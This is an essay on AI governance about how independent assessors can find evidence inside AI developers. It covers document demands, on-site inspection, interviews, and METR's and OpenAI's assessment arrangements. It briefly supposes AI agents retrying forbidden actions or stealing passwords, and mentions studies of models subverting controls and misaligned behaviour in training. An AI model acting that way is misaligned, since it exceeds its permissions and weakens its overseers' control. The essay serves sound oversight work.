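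Much of that time went on arguments that the opposing sides had to take to a judge. A British auditor can require an answer without going to court first, and an AI law could give assessors the same power. The assessor and developer could also agree at the start on standing categories to disclose, such as every new model in internal use and every run of a danger test. The developer would then add new items as they arose, under a duty like the one in Rule 26 to correct its earlier answers. A daily fine would reduce the benefit of stalling.

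When an answer to a formal demand could lead to a penalty, lawyers may narrow it, as they may with signed statements. METR's informal exchange with Anthropic exposed a mistake about training pressure because Anthropic was willing to investigate and correct itself. Assessors would do well to ask informally first and make a formal demand only when an answer is late, vague or contradicted by other records.

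### Demanding the evidence in the five cases

To find the missing model in case (a), the assessor should demand records of every model that any employee or agent can run, including experimental ones. The developer then couldn't claim that an experimental model did not count. A witness who has to testify for the whole company would also need to ask the research group about its models. If someone is deliberately hiding the model, the threat of a penalty may not be enough, but an assessor with power over third parties could demand billing records from the cloud provider.

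The right to demand documents works best on the dropped result in case (b). A demand for every run of every hacking test, including runs that staff considered faulty, covers the first score even if the assessor does not know it exists. The engineer no longer has to decide whether the first run was relevant. The testing system probably keeps these records together, so finding them would take little work, and the engineer can attach an explanation of the repair.

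Evidence of the incident in case (c) is harder to get, because the assessor has to choose whose chat messages to demand and doesn't know the names of the three engineers. Demanding everybody's messages would be expensive and intrusive. The assessor could start with a list of passwords changed outside the normal schedule, find out who changed them, and demand those people's messages for that week. The writers suing Meta used early documents to identify four more employees in much the same way. Without such a lead, the assessor would have to rely on search terms, and engineers joking about a problem may not use the expected words.

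An assessor cannot learn of the engineer's concern in case (d) by demanding documents, because no document records it. If the assessor could also require explanations, as a British auditor can, the engineer would have to answer if asked about long tasks. But the assessor would still have to pick her out from thousands of employees. A witness for the company would probably not know about a remark she made to one colleague over lunch.

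In case (e), the assessor can demand the rule that erases logs after 30 days and any record that the agent ran in April, but the developer cannot produce a log it no longer has. A right that exists before the assessor arrives is much more useful. If the law or a contract had let the assessor order the developer in March to keep its agent logs, the April log would still have existed in June.

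## The right to be on site and look

An inspector has the right to enter a place and look around. Unlike someone who demands documents, an inspector doesn't have to describe the evidence first. In case (a), an assessor who can open the system that runs the developer's models may notice the seventh model without having heard of it before. Inspection can therefore add to K, the evidence the assessor knows about.

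An inspector who stays on site can also see evidence before it disappears. If the assessor in case (e) had been working at the developer since March, it could have read the April log before the system erased it.

How much an inspector finds depends on what the right of entry covers, when they can use it, and whether they understand what is there. American law has long dealt with these issues in banking, nuclear power and drug manufacturing.

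### Banks, reactors and drug factories

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has compared METR's new position at the company to that of resident bank examiners. Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code is the legal basis for examining national banks. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises these banks, appoints examiners and decides how often they visit. An examiner can investigate all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Examiners can also investigate affiliated companies as far as necessary to understand their dealings with the bank. If an affiliate refuses to be examined, the bank can lose its right to operate.

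The main rule for nuclear plants is section 50.70 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and the owner must give them a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Once they have met the requirements for security and radiation protection, they get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Employees may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

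A companion rule, section 50.9, requires the information that a company running a plant gives the NRC, and the records it has to keep, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The company must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying anything with significant implications for public safety. These duties apply even though inspectors are free to look around the plant.

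Drug inspectors have a narrower right. Under section 374 of title 21 of the US Code, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officers can enter a factory at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice, which they can hand over at the door. If the factory makes medicines for people, they can inspect records, processes and equipment that bear on whether the products break the law.

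| | National banks | Nuclear power plants | Drug factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector may open | All the affairs of the bank, and relevant affairs of its affiliates | Records, premises, activities and nuclear materials related to the licence | Equipment, materials, records and processes that bear on the law's requirements |
| When | As often as the Comptroller judges necessary | At any time, for resident inspectors | At reasonable times, with a written notice for each inspection |
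| What is excluded | No category of record | Matters unrelated to the licence | Financial and pricing data, most sales and personnel data, and some research data |

The bank examiner's power would suit AI assessors best, because nobody has to decide in advance which of the company's affairs are relevant. Copying the drug law's exclusion of research data would be a serious mistake. A drug company's research is mostly separate from its factory, but an AI developer may use an experimental model to write code for its next product. The seventh model in case (a) belongs to a research group, so a developer could legally withhold it under such an exclusion.

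A separate law also lets a bank show examiners confidential communications with its lawyers without giving up its right to withhold them from everyone else. An AI law would need a similar provision before developers would willingly show an assessor a lawyer's account of an incident.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The cooling water in the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks out and becomes concentrated. In February 2002 the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, shut the reactor down to refuel it and to inspect the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Similar tubes at other plants had cracked.

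In March, workers repairing one of the tubes found a cavity beside it more than six inches deep. Acid had dissolved the steel of the lid down to a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick. The lining was meant to resist corrosion, but it was now also holding in the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the top of the vessel.

Resident inspectors worked at the plant throughout the years when the acid was corroding the lid, and much of the evidence was available. Workers had seen boric acid on the lid during earlier refuelling shutdowns, and in 2000 they photographed rust-coloured deposits running down from it. In the building around the reactor, staff repeatedly had to clean boric acid off the air coolers. They also had to change the radiation monitors' filters far more often than usual because fine rust particles were clogging them.

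The NRC set up a task force to find out why its own staff had missed the problem. In *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), it concluded that the damage was preventable and gave three main reasons why nobody had prevented it:

1. The NRC, the plant and the nuclear industry had not properly reviewed and followed up relevant experience at other plants. They had known for about ten years that such damage was possible.
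2. The plant had not made sure that safety problems got proper attention.
3. The NRC had not combined the information it already had into its judgment of how safely the plant was operating.

The third reason matters most to an assessor who wants a right of inspection. NRC inspectors knew about several of the warning signs but did not connect them or realise how serious they were. The NRC also regarded Davis-Besse as well run, so its staff had less reason to treat clogged filters as a symptom of something worse. The lid was hard to see because it lay under insulation in an area that people rarely entered while the reactor was running, but an inspector who understood boric acid corrosion could have asked to see it at the next shutdown.

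The duty to give complete and accurate information also failed. In August 2001 the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse about their earlier inspections of these tubes. FirstEnergy's replies made its inspections seem more thorough than they had been, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February instead of requiring a shutdown by the end of December. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, partly because the company had given it incomplete and inaccurate information. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The penalties may have deterred other companies, but they came years too late to help the inspectors find the hole.

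One near-accident isn't enough to estimate how often resident inspectors fail, since a leak that an inspector catches early doesn't lead to a task force report. It does show that an inspector can be on site, with the evidence available, and still find nothing. An assessor at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. For example, one team's log might show an agent retrying a forbidden action, while another team complains that its passwords keep expiring. The assessor could read both on the same afternoon and think neither worth mentioning.

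The task force recommended, among other things, better training for inspectors on boric acid corrosion and better use of experience from other plants. Assessors of AI developers could likewise study incidents at every developer before inspecting one. This is difficult when developers keep incidents confidential, and an assessor who works at several companies may have promised each of them not to use what it learned there at another.

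### Inspections at random or by choice

An inspector with full access still has to decide where to look first. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied this decision in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where many factories exceeded legal pollution limits. Working with the state's environmental regulator, they roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 factories. They assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose the targets.

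Inspectors found more violations through the extra inspections, but factories in the treated group improved their compliance only slightly. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme polluters, and inspectors visiting at random usually found factories whose violations were too small for those penalties.

When officials could choose which factories to inspect, they concentrated on the ones they suspected. Half of the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator chose its targets and how factories responded, and estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

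This is good evidence for letting inspectors follow their suspicions, but the threefold figure measures how much cleaner factories became, not how many hidden facts inspectors found. It also comes from the model, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. Officials still did much better than chance, and would have done better still with good measurements.

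An assessor of an AI developer might have even weaker information. Suppose a developer has 100 teams, five of which have had serious incidents they never reported, and the assessor has time to examine ten. If it chooses them at random, it has a 58% chance of missing all five. Choosing teams on suspicion should improve those odds, but only if the suspicion comes from a useful source. If the assessor relies on the official incident log, it will visit the teams that report their incidents and miss the three engineers in case (c), who reported nothing.

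The assessor could sensibly choose most of the ten teams on suspicion and a few at random. The random visits check the assessor's judgment. If they turn up as many problems as the others, the assessor's suspicions are a poor guide to where the problems are. The assessor should make both selections, because a developer that picked the teams would again be choosing what to disclose.

### Inspectors who arrive without warning

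The FDA's experience in India is relevant to whether a company should know that inspectors are coming. The agency can legally inspect drug factories in the United States without notice, and it often does. It has commonly given factories abroad weeks of notice, partly because inspectors need visas and travel arrangements. In January 2014 it began a trial in India in which inspectors gave little or no notice, and it ended the trial in July 2015.

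The journalist Katherine Eban describes the results in *Bottle of Lies* (2019), her book about fraud in the generic drug industry. During the trial, the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious classification rose to almost 1.6 times its earlier level. At a Ranbaxy drug factory in Toansa, investigators arrived on a Sunday, a day before staff expected them, and found employees backdating documents.

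At Toansa, the FDA found that when materials failed a quality test, staff retested them until they got an acceptable result, and did not report or investigate the failures. This closely resembles the dropped result in case (b). With another day to prepare, staff might have produced a set of records containing only the passes.

The 60% figure is weaker evidence than the results from Gujarat because the FDA did not choose at random which Indian factories would get notice, so there was no proper comparison group. When the agency stopped giving notice, inspectors may also have become stricter or started visiting worse factories. Still, the rise was large, and what investigators saw at Toansa plausibly explains at least part of it. The FDA seems to have found the approach worthwhile, since it announced in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories.

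Unannounced visits are most useful when a company could change the evidence quickly. A factory can mop its floors and forge a test sheet overnight, but it can't replace its machinery. An AI developer can delete a model's files, move a job to other computers or switch on a safeguard within minutes. Altering months of linked records without leaving a trace would be much harder. Unannounced visits should therefore help assessors most with checking present practices, such as whether a safeguard is running, and least with investigating old training runs.

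Resident assessors are already on site, but a developer may still get advance warning of which teams they will visit. It can often see which internal files a person opens, so staff who watch what an assessor reads on Monday can guess which team the assessor will visit on Tuesday. AI developers need an equivalent of the nuclear rule against announcing inspectors. For instance, a developer could keep security records of which files assessors open but bar the teams under examination from seeing those records.

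### Two proposals for access to AI developers

Charnock and colleagues apply the practice of these older industries to AI in a paper for GovAI, a research organisation. They propose giving assessors the same access to computer systems, staff and documents as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models act as people intend. Assessors would look freely at whatever this access covers, and the paper's principle of granting requests unless there is a specific reason to refuse makes sense as a supplement for anything else.

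Charnock and colleagues list four ways to time an assessment. It can happen when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an event such as a serious incident, or unannounced when the assessor chooses. They recommend a continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. A continuous assessor can check whether a developer has fixed a problem, and can start quickly after an incident because it already knows the systems.

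The AI Evaluator Forum asks for slightly more in its open letter. The letter's fifth condition is access equivalent to that of the company's "own highly privileged employees", including the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who do comparable work. It makes an exception for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering finding. It also wants several organisations with different expertise to work inside each company.

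Both proposals define an assessor's access by comparison with an employee's, so the choice of employee matters. Suppose the risk assessment team in case (a) has never heard of the research group's model and has no permission to see it. An assessor with the same access as that team would miss the model too. The assessor would be better able to find omissions with the access of a security administrator, who can see everything that runs on the company's computers. That access could be limited to reading lists of models and jobs, so that the assessor could not copy the models themselves.

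Developers have reason to be cautious about such broad access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people working on site will come across sensitive information by accident, and that developers fear what assessors might find and whom they might tell. They suggest precautions that include vetting assessors, limiting what they can take away, and supervising them. Supervision needs care, because an engineer may say less to an assessor when a company minder is present. Nuclear inspectors get a private office, and AI assessors may also need one.

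### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to these proposals. In October 2026 the company gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to its internal tools. According to EconoTimes, their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, although Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of sensitive information.

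*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the terms in more detail. Anthropic excludes a few categories of information that it defined in advance, such as customer data, privileged communications with lawyers, and the internal design, or architecture, of its models. It encourages employees to share other information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The six people from METR must keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

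Anthropic excludes architectural details on the grounds that a leak could be damaging, since METR also works with other companies, and that such details usually matter little to a risk assessment. The first reason is persuasive, but the second is doubtful because METR had relied on architectural details for one of the conclusions in its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic can share these details after explicit internal approval if they are highly relevant to a question, but an assessor may not know they are relevant until it has seen them.

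春夏冬 explains that on-site access is the highest of three levels that Anthropic offers. At the lowest level, the company supplies only what an assessor needs for a narrow investigation and must approve anything the assessor publishes. At the middle level, the assessor sees more and can publish without approval. The assessor can observe training and safeguards from inside the company only at the highest level.

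Two other reviews of Anthropic show what assessors can do without such access. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, reviewed part of one of the company's risk reports. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic also answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, but SecureBio had to think of each question itself.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication of their review. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against human wishes was low as of July 2026. But 春夏冬 reports that they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and doubted that the methods in the risk report would reliably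 detect a high risk. Reviewers who can read only a company's report can find weaknesses in its argument, but they have little chance of finding an incident that its writers never heard about.

METR's new access is a large improvement, and six people with company laptops could plausibly find the seventh model in case (a) or the two test runs in case (b). But the arrangement is voluntary, unlike a bank examiner's rights. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support assessors inside companies, including their funding and access. A law would matter most when an assessor has found something alarming and the developer wants the assessor to leave, because a contract handles that situation worst.

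### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access for independent evaluators. Ten days later, the company published four areas and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them.

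| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Access follows rules set for each part of the work |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's actions, and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only this run |
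| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training and correcting faults in it | Analysis of models' internal workings | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's first assessment covers reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for what it does. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes let METR set its own priorities within the selected run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. This is a real but limited right of inspection. METR may well find something in that run that nobody could have described in advance. But if the worst behaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR could examine every record open to it and see nothing wrong.

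Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as greater than outside evaluators have generally had, but not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It expects a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

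Several researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow areas to examine and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She also points out that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for the incident in case (c), which is recorded only in a chat channel. An employee who wanted to know why a password had changed would probably look there first.

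OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. This can be true even if the access is not employee-like, since assessors may be shown sensitive tools and models but not be allowed to look through ordinary files.

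Mowshowitz distinguishes Altman's promise from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. He thinks the new agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but not the promise. That seems right, especially since one of the four assessors says as much about its own access. OpenAI could still keep the promise, because Altman did not say that employee-like access would begin with the first pilot. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but it accepted the narrower terms in November. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses that OpenAI has agreed to let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

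### Whether access produces evidence

Even the most generous terms of access do not guarantee that assessors will find evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) covers how to make sure that outside evaluators' access leads to useful results. Davis-Besse is probably the best example of access not being enough, since the inspectors there had access equivalent to an employee's and the rust was in the filters.

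An assessor's chance of finding a problem is s × r, where s is the chance that it looks at a particular piece of evidence and r is the chance that it recognises the importance of what it sees. If s is 0.8 and r is 0.1, the chance is 8%. Giving the assessor access to everything raises s to 1, but the chance of a finding rises only to 10%. Keeping access the same and raising r to 0.5 increases it to 40%. If the assessor is confined to one training run, however, s may be close to zero for everything outside that run, and more expertise would barely help.

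EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, similarly argued that reviewers need skills suited to the systems they assess. She also said that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and warned that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it.

Assessors can also have more access than they have time to use. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in involved so much material that the assessors had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Six people at Anthropic will face the same difficulty if they try to follow the work of thousands of employees and their agents. They will need to sample that work and get help from people who already know which parts of the company deserve attention.

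An assessor that finds nothing should report where it looked, so that readers can judge what it could have found and what it could have missed. For example, instead of writing only "We found no unlisted models", it could write "We read the complete list of models running on the company's computers on three days that we chose without warning, and recognised every entry". It should also name the systems it never opened, including those it had permission to open.

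## Interviews with staff and tips from them

Assessors who can't read all of a developer's records can ask its employees where to look. Employees may know about evidence that the assessors' requests didn't cover, and they are often the only source for information that nobody wrote down.

In an interview, the assessor chooses whom to question and what to ask, and can press an awkward point, but it tends to hear about subjects it already had in mind. A tip is information that an employee volunteers. It can alert the assessor to evidence it would never have thought to ask for, but the assessor receives tips only if employees decide to send them.

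A spokesperson's prepared answer is curated disclosure rather than an interview or a tip, because colleagues and lawyers have usually agreed on the wording beforehand. It gives the assessor the company's official position, much like the testimony of a witness whom a company appoints in a lawsuit. An assessor who has met only spokespeople shouldn't report having "interviewed staff".

### What employees know that records don't show

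Written procedures can differ a lot from what people do. Suppose a developer's policy requires an engineer to review every alert from the system that monitors its AI agents. The engineers on night duty have learned that nearly all the alerts are false, so they close them in batches without reading most of them. The log records every alert as reviewed, and an assessor can learn what happened only from the engineers.

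Employees can also name other witnesses. Someone who knows almost nothing about an experimental model may still know who ran it. Employees can also reveal that a document exists, such as a spreadsheet of failed tests that one team keeps under a codename no outsider would search for. In case (b), the dropped result, a colleague may remember that the hacking test "had to be fixed" in March. The assessor can then ask for the score from before the fix, and would be able to tell if the request was refused.

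### How to conduct the interviews

The assessor should pick the interviewees itself, from a full staff directory and the duty rotas. A company that proposes the names will probably offer articulate people who think well of its safety work, even if it has no wish to mislead. AS 2110, the PCAOB's standard on identifying risks, likewise tells financial auditors to ask people outside management about fraud, and suggests employees with varying levels of authority. At an AI developer, the list should run from executives to night-shift engineers and include contractors, people who have recently left and a few names chosen at random.

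Interviewing more people also protects them. If an assessor talks to two members of a team and then asks to see a particular chat channel, the team's manager can easily guess who mentioned it. Guessing is much harder after 12 interviews.

Assessors should start with open questions, such as "Tell me about the last time an agent did something you didn't expect", which let an engineer describe an event in her own terms. A more specific question, such as "Has an agent ever stolen a password?", reveals what the assessor suspects, and an engineer who thinks of the event as a configuration fault can truthfully answer no. The assessor can then ask where people would have recorded the event, who else was involved and who disagreed with the decision. Someone who lost an argument about safety may remember the evidence well and be less inclined to call it irrelevant.

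The assessor should ask several people the same questions and compare their answers. If managers describe a safety review before every internal deployment but none of the engineers has ever attended one, the assessor has a discrepancy to investigate. Small disagreements are normal, and identical wording is more suspicious because it may mean that someone coached the staff.

The last step is to check each lead by finding a document or log, or by running a new test. A recollection that a model failed a test in March becomes much stronger evidence once the assessor has the score. If the assessor finds no record, they can still use the recollection but should describe it as one person's account.

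### When a manager or company lawyer is present

An engineer who criticises the monitoring system in front of her manager may be criticising his work, and he may decide her next pay rise. She will probably mention only what he already knows.

A company lawyer has a more legitimate reason to attend, since an employee can disclose confidential legal advice by mistake. But the lawyer represents the company, not the employee, and the company will learn who said what. Employees may also choose their words as if giving evidence in court.

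Nuclear inspectors can avoid both problems. Section 19.15 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets them consult workers privately as much as they think a thorough inspection requires, and lets workers raise problems with them in private. Assessors of AI developers should have the same right by default, and an employee who wants support could bring a colleague or lawyer they choose. If the developer insists on a minder, the assessor should say so in its report. The assessor could then focus its questions on where records are and who keeps them, because employees need less courage to answer those than to give an opinion of their manager's work.

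Private interviews offer little protection if the company can punish employees for talking about them. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined KBR, an engineering contractor, $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to sign a confidentiality statement that threatened them with discipline if they discussed their interviews without the legal department's approval. The SEC penalised KBR for the threat alone, without finding that it had stopped anyone from contacting the agency. The rule that the SEC enforced covers only communication with the agency, so an AI assessor would need its contract with the developer to give similar protection to employees who talk to the assessor.

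### How fraud comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members how the frauds they investigated were discovered. Its *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audit 14% and external audit 3%, although most of the employers had external auditors.

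The comparison is a little unfair to the auditors. Most of the cases involved theft of money or other assets, often in amounts too small to matter to a large company's accounts, and external auditors don't try to find every such theft. The tips came from customers and suppliers as well as staff. Employees sent 52% of them, so employee tips exposed about 22% of the frauds.

The association asked each investigator for the largest case they had worked on since January 2022. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The cases are therefore not a random sample, and tips may be overrepresented if they make it easier to identify a culprit.

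Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who also estimated how much fraud goes undetected, studied larger frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They collected 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that a court had dismissed or that had ended in very small settlements. They then read press reports and legal documents to find out who first exposed each fraud. Of the whistleblowers they counted, 17% were employees, 13% the news media, 13% industry regulators, 10% auditors and 7% the SEC.

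The figure for employees is fairly close to the 22% from the investigators' survey, although the frauds in the two studies differed. Both studies leave out frauds that nobody discovered, so neither figure is the chance that an employee will report a given fraud. Still, the figures suggest that an assessor who relies on documents alone would miss one of the more productive sources of evidence.

Dyck and colleagues also found that 82% of the whistleblowing employees whose names became public alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Financial rewards are a plausible reason for much of this gap, because the US government pays for a lot of health care and people who expose fraud against it can receive a share of what it recovers. Health care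 companies differ from others in many ways, though, so rewards may not explain all of it.

### What Boeing's employees told an expert panel

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then required an expert panel to examine the safety culture of companies like Boeing, whose own staff carry out some safety certification for the Federal Aviation Administration. Before publishing its report in February 2024, the panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and met employees at six of the company's sites.

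The documents described a company with a formal safety management system, several ways to report concerns and a policy against retaliation, but in interviews the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation. Many employees didn't know how the company measured safety or were confused about which reporting system to use, and some doubted that they could report a problem without suffering for it.

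Boeing had reorganised the unit that does certification work so that managers had fewer chances to interfere with its engineers. The panel agreed this was an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is sent home when work is short. That finding would have been very hard to reach from documents, and an outsider who had read only about the reorganisation might well have concluded that Boeing had solved the problem.

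The panel was investigating a culture, so employees' beliefs were the evidence it needed. An AI assessor who wants to know whether a monitor works needs more than employees' opinions. But a dozen interviews can show whether staff can explain how to report an incident, and if they can't, an empty incident log is little evidence that no incidents occurred.

### METR's interviews at Anthropic

METR tried this method on a small scale in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. After reading Anthropic's answers to its checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge on Slack, its internal messaging system. It let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews.

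The design was good because employees who haven't read the official answer can't simply repeat it, and because METR was free to approach people who had not volunteered. If an assessor holds the interviews first, it can still have the developer show its answers to staff, as METR also asked Anthropic to do.

METR had managed only one interview by the time it published the review. It found no substantial inconsistency, but one interview is weak evidence. If one in five of the relevant employees knew about a serious problem, and half of those would mention it, one interview would have a 10% chance of revealing it. Ten interviews would have a 65% chance, and 20 would have an 88% chance.

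METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. That answer is slightly narrower than the question, because an employee might have complained that an argument in the report was misleading without alleging that anyone had broken the policy. A better question would be how many concerns staff had raised on the subject, through any channel, and what each was about.

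Assessors have talked to more people since then, including about 15 in METR's 11-week study at Anthropic. Besides formal interviews, Charnock and colleagues' proposal for embedded assessments lists questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and access to messaging channels as ways to learn from staff. Meetings and channels are promising because the assessor can follow what staff tell each other about their work without having to think of a question.

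The agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 are more restrictive. Apollo Research can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of public reports, but it also gives the company a say over whether assessors can publish information that only employees can supply. Transluce lists models, evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents among the things its staff can use at OpenAI, and does not mention interviews. Transluce can take a disagreement about access to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

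### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

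OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. It also told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each of them had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it did concern that work. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

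The three former employees gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said that the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. In the letter that the three published on 8 October, they added that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.
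- **Wang** said that the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it.

They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They said the reasons given for the dismissals were pretexts and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

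It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, perhaps because doing so would expose confidential material or the employees' private affairs, and METR declined to comment. A developer must be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets, or it will stop giving assessors access. But Korbak's job was to pass information to an assessor, and by his account he never learned which message had broken the rules. If that is true, a colleague who takes over the job has no way to tell what is safe to share. The dismissals will probably affect other employees in much the same way whether or not they were justified, because those employees don't know the reasons either.

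The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and in November it signed up METR as one of the four assessors. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* recounts a similar, earlier dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. By his account, the company also told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him a warning.

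Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the latest dismissals show the danger of self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral. Developers could answer much of his criticism with a written rule on which information staff may give an assessor, and sharing anything within those limits would count as authorised. If the company later dismissed someone over contact with an assessor, it would have to give its reasons in writing, and someone independent of management would review them. Anthropic already encourages its staff to talk to METR, and they could cite this if challenged.

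### What California's law protects

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, bars AI developers from retaliating against some employees for protected reports, or using a contract or policy to prevent those reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

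If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and most engineers. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Many facts that would change an assessor's conclusion fall well short of that threshold.

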